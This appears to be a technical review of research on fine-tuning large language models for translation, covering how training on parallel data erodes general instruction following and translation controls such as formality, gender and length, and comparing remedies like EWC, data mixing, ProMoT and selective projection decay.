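In the third test, the model had to work out what a word referred to in a passage of about ten sentences. The German pronoun "sie", for example, can mean "she" or "it", depending on an earlier noun. Falcon-40B's accuracy fell from 91% to 85%. Training on separate sentence pairs gives a model no practice at using earlier sentences, which may explain the drop.

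In all three cases, larger training sets tended to cause larger losses, but the models kept much of their earlier abilities. Formality scores had almost no correlation with COMET scores for general quality (0.16).

Idioms were an exception. Stap and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B on translating sentences that contained idioms, but not on explaining the idioms. Its translations of the idioms stayed about as good or became less literal.

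As a remedy, the researchers added ordinary text in one language to the training data. They trained on 89,000 sentence pairs plus 89,000 passages of news commentary, keeping each paragraph's sentences together, and compared this with training on 89,000 or 178,000 sentence pairs alone. They ran this experiment only on LLaMA-7B.

| Measure | Parallel data only | Parallel data plus ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
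| Average COMET, general test (79.0 before tuning) | 80.9 with 89,000 pairs, 81.5 with 178,000 | 81.8 |
| Change in formal accuracy | Down by as much as 19.8 points | Down 2.5 points |
| Change in informal accuracy | Down by as much as 11 points | Down 0.7 points |
| Change in accuracy on Russian passages | Down by as much as 7.5 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Change in COMET, COVID-19 text into Chinese | Down 2.2 points with 178,000 pairs | Up 0.9 points |

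Doubling the parallel data improved general translation less than adding the news commentary did. Since the commentary isn't written as requests and answers, it probably helped by keeping the model closer to its behaviour after pretraining rather than by teaching it to follow instructions. Instruction following may be harder to preserve in models that are already instruction-tuned, since Scholz and colleagues report that methods meant to reduce general forgetting did not protect translation controls.

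### Questions and summaries after English–French training

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) tested tasks further from translation in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. Their main model was mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to fill gaps in multilingual text. They fine-tuned it on up to 64,000 English-to-French translation pairs (1,000 steps of 64 pairs each). They then tested it on eight other tasks, with one or four worked examples in each prompt.

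The table gives the results with four worked examples. The last column is for a two-stage training method the researchers developed to reduce the damage.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After standard fine-tuning | After two-stage fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (exact match, %) | 19.0 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| Questions from web searches (exact match, %) | 13.0 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 8.8 | 0.2 | 15.6 |
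| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.9 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
| News summaries (word-pair overlap) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Summaries of how-to articles (word-pair overlap) | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Whether one text implies another (accuracy, %) | 51.8 | 32.1 | 57.1 |
| Whether a word has the same sense twice (accuracy, %) | 49.7 | 49.1 | 50.3 |

The average across the eight tasks fell from 18.8 to 11.7 after standard fine-tuning. With only one worked example in the prompt, the fine-tuned model correctly answered fewer than 0.1% of the questions in either set. It did better with four examples, so it had kept some of its ability to answer questions.

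Wang and colleagues attribute much of the loss to format specialization. They use "format" to mean whatever the training outputs have in common, such as their language, length, style and punctuation. In English-to-French data, all the outputs are in French and restate the input. The fine-tuned model produced a fluent French translation when asked to translate into German. When asked to summarise an article about Amazon Prime, it wrote French sentences on the same subject.

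When asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, the model repeated the question, correctly answered "Milwaukee, Wisconsin", and then kept repeating questions and answers, so an exact-match test would give it no credit.

To find out when format specialization starts, the researchers used a simpler task, in which the model reads two texts and outputs "True" if the first implies the second and "False" otherwise. After 300 training steps, 90% of its responses to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, so were more than 99% of its responses to requests for German translations.

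They also made a copy of the training data with the labels shuffled, which can teach a model to write "True" or "False" but not when each is correct. They then compared the gradients, or the directions in which training would push the model's parameters, from the real and shuffled labels on the same inputs. The two gradients were almost identical at the start of training, with a cosine similarity near 1, but by step 400 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. The model was therefore learning mostly the format at first and the task itself later. The researchers didn't repeat this analysis with translation, where the format is more complex than a choice of two words.

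The English-to-French experiment was repeated with PaLM 8B, an ordinary next-token predictor. With one worked example, its accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 44.7% to 37.1%. Its BLEU score fell from 23.9 to 3.8 for translation into German and from 19.9 to 4.0 for translation into Romanian.

The model mostly continued to answer trivia questions, which look different from translation requests, but it produced French when asked for German, so the damage does not simply increase with distance from the training task. French may have replaced German because the two translation requests look almost the same. The models trained on maths problems also kept their training style mainly on requests that resembled those problems.

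These results seem to contradict those of Zhu and colleagues, whose model could translate into other languages after training on English-to-German pairs. But that model trained on 1,024 pairs with 31 wordings of the request, while Wang and colleagues used up to 64,000 pairs with a single wording. The models and training settings also differed, and neither group tested which of these differences matters.

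### Moving the format out of the model

The two-stage method, which Wang and colleagues call ProMoT, tries to store the format somewhere it can later be removed from.

In the first stage, the trainer freezes the whole model and adds a soft prompt before the input. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that the model processes like words, but training sets their values directly. The mT5 experiments used 100 vectors and trained them for up to 5,000 steps. Because a soft prompt has so few parameters, it should learn mostly the easy part of the task, which here includes writing in French.

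In the second stage, the trainer fine-tunes the model for up to 1,000 steps with the soft prompt frozen and still in place. The soft prompt already makes the model write French, so the remaining errors are mostly inaccurate translations. Fine-tuning therefore puts less pressure on the model's own parameters to produce French regardless of the input. After training, a user keeps the soft prompt for English-to-French translation and removes it for everything else.

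The two-stage model scored 41.3 BLEU on the training task, slightly below the standard model's 41.8. Its summaries did not recover, but as the table above shows, it kept most of its ability to answer trivia questions and translated into German and Romanian much better than before any fine-tuning. Learning to translate into French can evidently help with other languages if the model doesn't also learn to write only French.

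The order of the two stages matters. In the True/False experiment, training the soft prompt and the model together left accuracy on trivia questions below 1%. When LoRA replaced the soft prompt in the first stage of English-to-French training, the models scored at most 1.9 BLEU on German with one worked example, compared with 15.5 for the soft-prompt version.

Format specialization may not fully explain the drop in performance, though. PaLM 8B's average over the eight tasks was 26.1 before fine-tuning, 17.8 after standard fine-tuning and 22.4 after the two-stage method. The remaining drop could be due to another kind of forgetting, or to format that the soft prompt failed to absorb. The researchers acknowledge they can't guarantee how much it absorbs.

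### The missing test of open-ended requests

A direct test would be to fine-tune a base model on translations alone and then score its answers to open-ended requests. None of the experiments above did this. Zhu, Li, Stap and their colleagues tested only translation. Wang and colleagues tested other tasks, but always with worked examples in the prompt, so their scores would not show whether a model had started to answer requests without examples.

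Qorib and colleagues tested their 1.1-billion-parameter model on eight sets of English commonsense questions. The model trained on parallel data in all directions averaged 49.1% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for the model trained without parallel data. This suggests that the training did little harm to what the model knew in English. But the questions were multiple choice, so the results don't show whether the model could write its own answers.

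In *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) continued training OLMo 2 7B on 34.7 billion tokens. They call one version "parallel only", but a quarter of its data repeats earlier training material, including instruction data. On three multiple-choice tests, it scored about the same as or higher than a version trained on ordinary multilingual text. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had not overfitted to translation, but multiple-choice tests don't measure how it would respond to a request for a recipe.

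*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes models closer to those needed for a direct test. The developers tuned their own multilingual model and EuroLLM 22B on translation requests to compare how well the two translate. Each model was tuned for 100 steps of about 4.7 million tokens per step.

A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no direct test either, though it may have missed one.

The runs below would all start from the same base model, one whose developers did not deliberately include instruction data in pretraining, such as OLMo-7B-Feb2024. The experiment should also be repeated with a recent model.

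| Fine-tuning data | Purpose of the run |
|---|---|
| None | To show what the model can do already, with and without worked examples |
| 32, 1,024, 100,000 and 1,000,000 sentence pairs | To show whether any gain appears early and later disappears |
| The same translations without requests or source sentences | To show whether translating matters, or only seeing well-formed responses |
| About 1,000 poems with their titles | To compare translation with another narrow task |
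| About 1,000 varied requests and answers | To show how much there was to gain |

The translation pairs should run in both directions, so that the model cannot succeed by always writing English. They should not contain questions followed by answers, because those would directly teach the model the behavior the experiment measures. The requests also need careful wording, because several of the 31 wordings that Zhu and colleagues used ask what a sentence means in the target language when the expected response is a translation. A model trained on those could learn to translate an idiom when a user wants an explanation.

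The main score would be the AlpacaEval win rate against the model tuned on varied requests, with no worked examples in the prompts. Researchers should also count how many responses answer the request, translate it, copy it or continue it with more requests, because any of the last three could produce the same low win rate. They should retry any failures with a few worked examples in the prompt.

The researchers should stop each run when translation quality is best, rather than use general requests to choose the stopping point, as the poem and maths experiments did. They should also test earlier versions.

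If existing results carry over, fine-tuning a base model on a small, varied set of translations would make it somewhat more likely to answer requests, and long training on translation into a single language would undo some of that. This is a guess, because the experiments measured other things. The smaller runs would take little compute, since Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on sets of that size in no more than 15 minutes on four H100 processors.

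## Training instruction-tuned models on translation

An instruction-tuned model already answers requests, so these experiments test how much of that ability remains after training on translations. Scholz and colleagues published the most direct test in September 2026. After training on a million sentence pairs, their model translated slightly better but followed general instructions less reliably. It also mostly stopped adjusting its translations on request, even though such requests are closer to its training than most instructions are.

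### The training runs and the three controls

In the first of two stages, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about a million sentence pairs, translating only into English from Amharic, Arabic or Spanish. They used this model to compare eleven methods of limiting forgetting. In the second stage, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English or Arabic–English pairs, half in each direction. They tested translation controls only in the second stage, partly because the 1B model followed them too poorly for a loss to show.

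The standard version was full fine-tuning on parallel data only. Each run made one pass over its training data. To measure general abilities, Scholz and colleagues averaged scores on eight benchmarks covering school maths, reading comprehension, exam questions, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, programming (two benchmarks) and following checkable instructions (IFEval).

The formality test uses data from *CoCoA-MT* (Nădejde, Currey and colleagues, 2022). Each English sentence comes with a formal and an informal translation, and translators marked the words that differ, such as "Könnten Sie" and "Könntest du" for "Could you" in German. An output counts as formal if it contains a marked formal phrase and no marked informal one, and as informal if the reverse is true. The test excludes outputs that fit neither description, which removed about half of the Spanish outputs after fine-tuning.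 The score is the share of remaining outputs with the requested formality, averaged over formal and informal requests.

A model that ignores the requested formality still scores about 50 on this test. If 90% of its translations are informal regardless of the request, it gets 90% on the informal requests and 10% on the formal ones, which averages 50. One of the fine-tuned models came close to this, with 93.7% and 11.2%.

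Scholz and colleagues tested control of grammatical gender with sentence pairs from *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), which differ only in whether they refer to a man or a woman. Currey and colleagues designed the pairs to check that a translation keeps the gender of the source. Scholz and colleagues reversed the task by asking for masculine forms when the source uses "she" and feminine forms when it uses "he". A translation fails if it contains any word found only in the reference translation with the gender that wasn't requested. This is a harsh test of a translation-tuned model, because training on ordinary parallel data nearly always rewards keeping the source's gender.

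In the length test, the model is instructed to write a translation with fewer or more characters than the source. The score is how often the output is shorter or longer, as instructed, than the same model's translation without the instruction. The score therefore measures whether the instruction had an effect, but not whether the model met the target.

### Better translations, fewer instructions followed

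The table gives the 8B model's scores before and after standard fine-tuning. The Arabic average for the controls leaves out formality because there was no Arabic data for it.

| Measure | Before Spanish | After Spanish | Before Arabic | After Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, training language pair | 86.0 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Average of eight general benchmarks | 66.8 | 55.8 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
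| Average of translation controls | 71.1 | 32.3 | 66.8 | 28.9 |

The Spanish model kept 84% of its general score but only 45% of its score on the controls. The Arabic model kept 88% and 43%. Both models lost more on the controls, the instructions closest to the training task. These figures overstate the Spanish model's performance, since a model that ignored every formality request would still get about 17 points toward the average.

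The individual controls show that little was left. The Spanish run also affected requests for German, which was not in its training data.

| Control | Before Spanish training | After Spanish training |
|---|---|---|
| Formality, into Spanish | 86.6 | 56.1 |
| Formality, into German | 94.0 | 58.8 |
| Grammatical gender, into Spanish | 51.5 | 17.8 |
| Grammatical gender, into German | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| Shorter on request, Spanish–English | 80.4 | 21.4 |
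| Longer on request, Spanish–English | 70.2 | 24.5 |

The German results suggest that the model learned more generally to disregard everything in a translation request except the sentence and the target language, rather than simply losing its knowledge of polite Spanish. Its German translations no longer changed much with the request for formality, though they were almost as good as before, with COMET falling only from 87.6 to 87.4.

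Closeness to the training task therefore doesn't fully predict the damage. The model could still translate into German, which is at least as close to translating into Spanish as formal translation is. This is possibly because the requested language varied during training, so the model had to keep using that part of the prompt, while nothing in the data depended on formality or length.

Far transfer is harder to judge, because Scholz and colleagues did not collect answers to open-ended requests such as recipes. The closest measure is IFEval, on which the model's score fell from 78.7% to 53.0% after Spanish training and to 56.9% after Arabic training. That is a serious loss, but the model still followed more than half of the instructions after training on a million translations, so it could do more than translate.

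Scores on the other benchmarks fell unevenly. The two programming scores dropped by only about 3 points in the Spanish run, and the graduate-level science score dropped by 1. The score on DROP, whose questions require reasoning over a paragraph, fell from 61.5 to 36.4. IFEval and DROP together account for more than half of the decline in the general average.

The DROP result may reflect the format of the model's answers more than its reading ability. When the researchers added 800 general and 800 formality examples to the million pairs, the model scored 62.3 on DROP, slightly above its starting score, while its IFEval score recovered only to 59.9. So few examples are unlikely to have preserved a reading ability that the other training was destroying. More likely, they kept the model writing its answers in the form the scoring program expects.

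In the first stage, the 1B model learned more on Amharic than on Spanish without forgetting more. It gained 25.9 COMET points on Amharic and lost 6.3 points on the general average, compared with a gain of 4.9 and a loss of 7.0 on Spanish.

In Spanish, the 8B model lost 11.0 points and the 1B model lost 7.0, even though the 8B model's translations improved less. But both losses are about 16% of the starting scores, and in Arabic the 8B model lost proportionally less than the 1B model (12% against 18%). Scholz and colleagues caution that model size, translation directions and data source all changed between the stages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

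### What each remedy holds fixed

As the model learns to translate, the eleven methods all try to keep it close to what Scholz and colleagues call an anchor, which can be a set of other examples, the model's outputs or its original parameters. The table shows selected results for the 8B model. All of these runs translated about equally well, with COMET scores between 86.8 and 87.0 for Spanish and between 86.2 and 86.8 for Arabic.

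| Method | General, Spanish | Controls, Spanish | General, Arabic | Controls, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 55.8 | 32.3 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, 10,000 general examples | 65.1 | 35.3 | 66.1 | 32.7 |
| Mixing in 1,600 control examples, test prompts | 56.5 | 65.8 | 59.8 | 55.1 |
| Mixing in 800 general and 1,600 control examples, test prompts | 60.6 | 67.0 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
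| Same mixture, different control prompts | 60.9 | 33.7 | 61.7 | 27.3 |
| Averaging with a separately trained model | 61.5 | 36.8 | 62.5 | 33.2 |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 57.8 | 32.1 | 60.4 | 26.1 |
| Freezing the bottom four layers | 54.3 | 32.5 | 56.9 | 25.5 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 61.3 | 33.2 | 62.0 | 27.3 |
| Selective projection decay | 60.2 | 53.3 | 63.2 | 39.7 |

**Elastic weight consolidation.** Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced this method, known as EWC, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It makes important parameters expensive to change by adding a penalty to the training loss:

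loss = translation loss + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The sum runs over all the parameters. θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning. Fᵢ is an estimate of the parameter's importance (its Fisher information), computed from squared gradients on examples of the abilities to protect. A large Fᵢ means a small change in the parameter would noticeably change the model's predictions on those examples. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

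The penalty for changing a parameter is proportional to the parameter's importance and to the square of the change, so doubling the change quadruples the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value and is stiffer for more important parameters. They found that penalizing changes to all parameters equally reduced forgetting but left the network little room to learn a new task, while weighting the penalty by importance let it learn the new task and still forget less of the old one.

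Scholz and colleagues took Tülu 3, a public instruction-tuning dataset, and removed its synthetic instruction-following examples, which might have resembled the IFEval test. They estimated importance from 10,000 of the remaining examples and set λ to 1,000. EWC preserved general abilities better than any other method tested. In the Spanish run, it matched the COMET score of standard fine-tuning, lost 1.7 points on the general average, and scored 72.1% on IFEval.

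It barely helped with the translation controls. The model scored 55.5 on formality, slightly below standard fine-tuning, and 18.2 on grammatical gender. It produced a longer translation on request somewhat more often (37.2% against 24.5%), but its COMET score under that instruction fell to 74.3, so many of the longer outputs were probably bad translations.

An alternative is data mixing, which keeps training the model on the abilities it should retain. The researchers added 800 examples of formality control and 800 of grammatical gender control to the million translation pairs. The Spanish model scored 65.8 on these controls, and 67.0 when the mix also included 800 general examples.

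Both scores combine uneven results across instruction types. In the second of these runs, the model scored 95.1 on formality and 78.4 on grammatical gender, well above its scores before any fine-tuning. Compliance with length instructions stayed at about 27% because the mixture had no examples of them. Similarly, mixing in only gender examples did not preserve formality.

The control examples in these two runs used the same wording as the test. When Scholz and colleagues changed the training wording but kept the mixture of 800 general and 1,600 control examples, the score on the controls was 33.7, about the same as with no control examples. The change in wording was modest. For formality, the test prompt included the phrase "while maintaining a formal tone", and the alternative training prompt was an instruction to use the formal form of address. Much of the apparent protection therefore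 depended on training with the test's wording. The Arabic run is a partial exception, since training with different prompts left German gender control at 37.3%, compared with 8.5% after standard fine-tuning.

**Anchoring to outputs.** Four methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to the translations in the training data. One penalises the model when its probabilities differ from those of a frozen copy. The other three skip or give less weight to certain tokens in the loss, such as those to which the original model assigns very low probability. None of the four scored above 32.5 on the Spanish controls or above 57.8 on the general average.

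Scholz and colleagues point out that all four methods apply their constraint only to translation examples. This restricts the model on translation, where it is supposed to change, but leaves it free to change on every other kind of request. One of the methods skips tokens for which the model is confident of a different answer, but in the Spanish run fewer than one token per batch met its conditions.

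**Selective projection decay.** Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, proposed pulling parameters back towards their starting values only at certain moments. At each training step, the method computes this quantity for each block of weights:

c = −g · (θ − θ₀)

Here g is the gradient of the training loss, and θ − θ₀ is the change in the block's parameters since training began. Since −g points towards lower loss, a positive c means that moving further in the same direction should keep reducing the loss, so the method leaves the block alone. A negative c means that moving further would probably raise the loss, so the method moves the block part of the way back.

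The size of the pull depends on how much the latest step added to the distance from the start. If a step moves a block from a distance of 9.8 to 10, it accounts for 2% of the total. Scholz and colleagues used a strength setting of 5, so the method reduces the distance by five times that share, or 10%, which brings it to 9.

Of the methods that used no control examples, this one preserved the most control over translations. Spanish formality control scored 72.0, gender control scored 38.5, and the model shortened its translations on request 58% of the time. The Arabic average of 39.7 makes the result look better than it is, because gender control scored only 29.7 and COMET fell to 75.2 when the model had to write longer translations.

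Selective projection decay has a lower general average than LoRA, at 60.2, entirely because of its DROP score of 27.1. Over the other seven benchmarks, its Spanish average is 64.9, close to EWC's 65.5 and well above LoRA's 60.6. If the DROP scores mostly reflect answer format, selective projection decay is the best compromise for someone who can't predict which controls users will want.

### Why the controls are hard to protect

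Scholz and colleagues attribute EWC's failure to preserve the controls to where the translation gradients act. EWC matched the translation quality of standard fine-tuning while preserving general abilities, so learning to translate apparently doesn't require large changes to the parameters behind those abilities. But the model uses the controls while translating, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from the translation data at every step, and a fixed penalty may not be enough to keep them from changing.

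The researchers describe this explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not measure how far individual parameters moved. They examined one alternative explanation, that general examples give too little weight to the parameters behind the controls. When they estimated importance from the 1,600 control examples instead, the Spanish model still scored only 34.8 on the controls, and its general average fell to 58.1. Importance was also spread across the layers in nearly the same way for both kinds of example, though the importance of individual parameters within a layer could still differ.

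A stronger penalty might have worked better. Scholz and colleagues chose their settings mainly on the 1B model, based on translation quality and general benchmarks, and adjusted them only slightly for the larger model. They did not report searching for the penalty that best preserves the controls, so it is unclear how much preserving them would reduce translation quality.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the requests. Every training example contained an instruction to translate "the given sentence" into a language, and the formality test uses nearly the same instruction with a few words added. After a million examples, the model may respond to the familiar part of the request and ignore the rest. This would explain why control examples helped only when their wording matched the test. The behavior also resembles the earlier result in which a model trained on English-to-French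 translation answered requests for German in French but could still answer trivia questions.

The two explanations are compatible, since a habit of disregarding extra words must be stored in some parameters, but they imply different things about the lost ability. If the model has learned to treat a formality request as an ordinary translation request, it may still be able to write a formal translation when the request looks different or includes a few worked examples. Stap and colleagues included such examples in their tests of base models and found much smaller losses in formality, although their models and training data also differed. Scholz and colleagues tested only without examples, so their results show that the controls stopped working in practice, but not that the model forgot how to carry them out.

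### Model size, data size and LoRA

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, asked when training on some language pairs makes a model worse at others. They compared specialised translation models with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using datasets of 117,000 and 54 million sentence pairs. They did not test general benchmarks or translation controls.

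Models forgot more when they were smaller or trained on more data. Since the two datasets also differed in quality and languages, Liu and Niehues repeated the comparison with samples from the larger one. With 12,000 sentence pairs per language pair, scores on other translation directions barely changed. With 120,000, they began to fall, especially for translation into new languages, and with 1.2 million the losses were severe.

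Scholz and colleagues used a million examples for one language pair, close to the largest of these samples, but their model's German hardly suffered. This may be partly due to the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Liu and Niehues fully fine-tuned their 7B model with a rate a hundred times as high. The number of sentence pairs is therefore not enough to predict forgetting.

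Training on even the small dataset made the model much worse at producing the requested language when neither language was English. Liu and Niehues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to translate between English and five other languages, then asked it to translate between those five, such as from German to Czech. The share of outputs in the right language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%. Every German sentence in the training data had an English translation, so the model could learn to translate German into English regardless of the language requested. But translation from English into languages outside the training data improved.

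The researchers largely prevented this by writing the training and test instructions in the target language instead of English. With this change, 82.0% of outputs were in the right language, and COMET for these pairs was 70.9, compared with 57.2 with English instructions and 63.8 before fine-tuning. Both versions used the same sentence pairs, so the failure came from how the model had learned to use the instructions rather than from a loss of Czech.

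Keeping the request in ordinary language also helped. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct once with written instructions and once with special language tokens instead. On translation directions with a new target language, the model trained with written instructions averaged 65.3 COMET, slightly above its 64.0 before fine-tuning, while the model trained with tokens fell to 60.9. Instruction following can evidently protect other translation abilities during fine-tuning if the training data still contains written instructions.

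Liu and Niehues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both fully and with LoRA, and the two versions forgot about equally. This differs from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which reports that LoRA preserved earlier abilities better than full fine-tuning when models were trained on code. When they were trained on maths, LoRA with a high rank forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. Liu and Niehues suggest that LoRA helps less with translation because the models can already translate, so even full fine-tuning doesn't need to change them much.

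The results of Scholz and colleagues don't fit either view neatly, but they show that training few parameters is not a dependable way to preserve instruction following. On the 1B model, LoRA's general scores were within about a point of standard fine-tuning. On the 8B model they were 5.5 points higher for Spanish and 3.5 higher for Arabic, but much of the gain came from DROP. The IFEval score was also higher with LoRA (65.2% against 53.0% in the Spanish run), while scores on the exam questions were lower. LoRA made almost no difference to the translation controls in Spanish and left them slightly worse in Arabic.

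### Other models and other kinds of training

Scholz and colleagues trained only Llama 3 models. They tested the controls only for Spanish, Arabic and German, and used only supervised training on fixed translations. Models from other families may start with stronger or weaker control over their translations, and other training methods may damage that control less.

A wider comparison supports their warning that general benchmarks can miss these losses. In *IFMTBench*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on translation requests with added conditions, such as using a glossary, keeping a file format intact or matching a style. Among the strongest models, rankings on these requests correlated at 0.67 with rankings on IFEval and at 0.52 with those on a newer general test (1 would mean the same order). A developer who checks only general instruction following could easily choose the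 wrong model for controlled translation.

The same comparison shows that a model can specialise in translation without losing the controls. Hy-MT2 A3B, a translation model from Tencent, scored 85.7, second to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 89.1. Sun and colleagues also work at Tencent, so the benchmark may suit the kinds of request the company trains for. Tencent trained Hy-MT2 with reinforcement learning aimed at translation, so it isn't an example of translation-only supervised fine-tuning.

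Some evidence from another model family also suggests that the training method matters. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Tibetan–Chinese translation. The model scored 47.0 on Chinese reading comprehension after reinforcement learning on its own outputs, compared with 41.8 after supervised training. However, the supervised version matched the reference translations more closely, and the paper did not test either version on translation controls.

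## General benchmark scores of released translation models

Two publicly available translation models score almost zero on general benchmarks, far below the models in the controlled experiments on parallel data. Rei and colleagues reported these scores when they compared their Tower+ models with other translation models and general-purpose models. The comparison is observational because the models differ in starting point, size, data and training method.

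| Model | M-ArenaHard win rate (%) | IFEval (%) | Translation into 7 languages (XCOMET) | IF-MT, following rules (1–6) | IF-MT, translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-R 13B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 80.97 | 1.71 | 78.11 |
| GemmaX 9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 84.26 | 1.52 | 68.95 |
| Tower-v2 70B | 4.01 | 51.22 | 86.40 | 3.14 | 87.82 |
| Tower+ 9B | 33.47 | 83.84 | 86.25 | 4.85 | 88.51 |
| Gemma-2 9B (general) | 13.38 | 66.86 | 81.93 | 5.07 | 88.51 |
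| Llama-3.3 70B (general) | 13.15 | 92.17 | 82.74 | 5.38 | 88.13 |

XCOMET, like COMET, is a neural measure of translation quality. GemmaX scores higher on it than Gemma-2 9B does, and ALMA-R scores nearly as high as Gemma-2 9B, so neither model is broken in general. Rei and colleagues work at Unbabel, which made Tower-v2 and Tower+, so they were comparing their own models with competitors'.

IF-MT is their own test of translation under instructions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote source texts with two to four checkable rules, such as a date format, and then judged how well each translation followed the rules. (The paper labels the IF-MT scores above as English to Chinese, but an appendix gives different scores under the same label, so these are probably for Spanish.)

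ALMA-R and GemmaX could not translate these texts at all until the researchers removed the rules from the prompt, so their scores of 1.71 and 1.52 are for prompts without the rules. Both scores are above the minimum of 1, probably because an ordinary translation satisfies some rules anyway, such as leaving web addresses unchanged.

### How developers trained ALMA-R and GemmaX

Xu and colleagues built ALMA from the base version of Llama-2. They had found that large amounts of parallel data could reduce translation quality. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on English-to-Russian pairs, COMET was highest with 10,000 or 100,000 pairs and fell with millions. With 20 million pairs, the model did about as well as one trained on the same data from random starting parameters, which suggests that the training had erased Llama-2's existing Russian ability.

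The 13-billion-parameter model was trained mostly on ordinary text, starting with 12 billion tokens in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English. It was then trained for two passes over 58,000 human-written translation examples. In the version that became ALMA-R, this second stage used LoRA and changed only 12 million parameters. Every example had the same wording, an instruction to translate "this" from one named language to another, followed by labelled lines for the source sentence and its translation.

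Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, added a third stage, in which the model learned to prefer one translation to another. For each source sentence they collected a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. Two automatic quality models scored all three, and the researchers kept the best and the worst. The loss for each pair is:

loss = −log σ(β log p(better | source) − β log p(worse | source)) − log p(better | source)

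The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. If the model assigns both translations the same probability, the first term is −log 0.5, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the better translation's log-probability is 10 higher than the other's, the first term drops to −log σ(1), or 0.31. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the better translation.

This preference-training stage used about 22,000 examples and again updated only the LoRA parameters. Bilingual raters' average score for a sample of Chinese-to-English translations rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. Both choices in every example were translations, so this stage did not train the model to do anything else, although preference training often makes models more helpful in conversation.

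GemmaX had much more parallel data. In *Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models at Practical Scale*, Cui, Gao and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Gemma-2 9B on up to 2 billion tokens for each of 28 languages. They used parallel data first and filled any shortfall with ordinary text. Each sentence pair appeared as two lines in random order, with no instruction. A model trained this way may learn to follow any sentence with its translation, even when the sentence is a request it should answer.

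The second stage used about 196,000 sentence pairs and the same prompt wording as ALMA. Cui and colleagues do not describe any preference training or general instruction data.

Both models thus started from base models and never had general instruction tuning. The Gemma-2 9B in the comparison is the instruction-tuned version, so its 67-point IFEval gap with GemmaX doesn't measure forgetting. The right baselines would be the base versions of Gemma-2 9B and Llama-2-13B, but Rei and colleagues give no scores for them.

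### What a score of zero can mean

GemmaX's 0.17% on IFEval is about one success in 541 prompts, and ALMA-R had none. M-ArenaHard extends a set of 500 prompts to five languages. If it uses all 500 in each language, ALMA-R's 0.2% is about five wins in 2,500 comparisons, and GemmaX's 0.02% is half a win, which could come from a single tie.

The IFEval scores look too low to be explained by poor instruction following alone. Some IFEval prompts forbid commas or set a maximum number of words, so a model that answered every prompt with "hello" would pass a few. A model that copied each prompt would also pass some, because prompts that require certain keywords contain them. Mistral-7B scored about 25% after training only on maths, coding and logic.

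IFEval's public scoring code counts an empty response as a failure, so a model that wrote nothing would score exactly zero. A score of zero seems more likely to come from empty output, or from a fault in passing the outputs to the scoring program, than from hundreds of ordinary wrong answers.

The training format could explain why a model would write nothing. In the translation examples, the model begins writing right after a label naming the target language and stops after one translation. A general request has no such label and usually ends in a complete sentence, after which the most probable next token may be the one that ends the reply.

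The translation tests provide some evidence of this kind of failure. Rei and colleagues noticed that ALMA-R and GemmaX often stopped after the first or second paragraph of a source text with line breaks, which they attribute to overfitting to a specific format. Stopping early helps explain why GemmaX has the worst IF-MT translations in the table even though it beats Gemma-2 9B on the other translation test.

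The prompts are another possible cause. For translation, Rei and colleagues used the wording each specialised model's developers recommend, but they don't say how they presented the IFEval and M-ArenaHard requests to those models. If they put a request inside the translation wording, a translation would be the correct response. If they used a chat model's special markers, ALMA-R and GemmaX would have received a format unlike their published training prompts. Plain text would be a fairer test, though even a base model with plenty of latent ability may fail it.

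A length limit is a less convincing explanation. The sample code on the model's download page, Hugging Face's *ALMA-13B-R*, cuts the input to 40 tokens and the output to 20. That is enough for its one-sentence example but far too little for most IFEval prompts. But there is no sign that Rei and colleagues used these settings, and ALMA-R could hardly have translated as well as it did under them. Truncated answers would also still pass some prompts that forbid commas.

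The scores are good evidence that ALMA-R and GemmaX are useless as general assistants in the form tested, but weak evidence about what they can do, because the raw outputs have not been published. Those outputs would resolve most of the uncertainty by showing whether the models wrote nothing, translated the requests or answered them badly.

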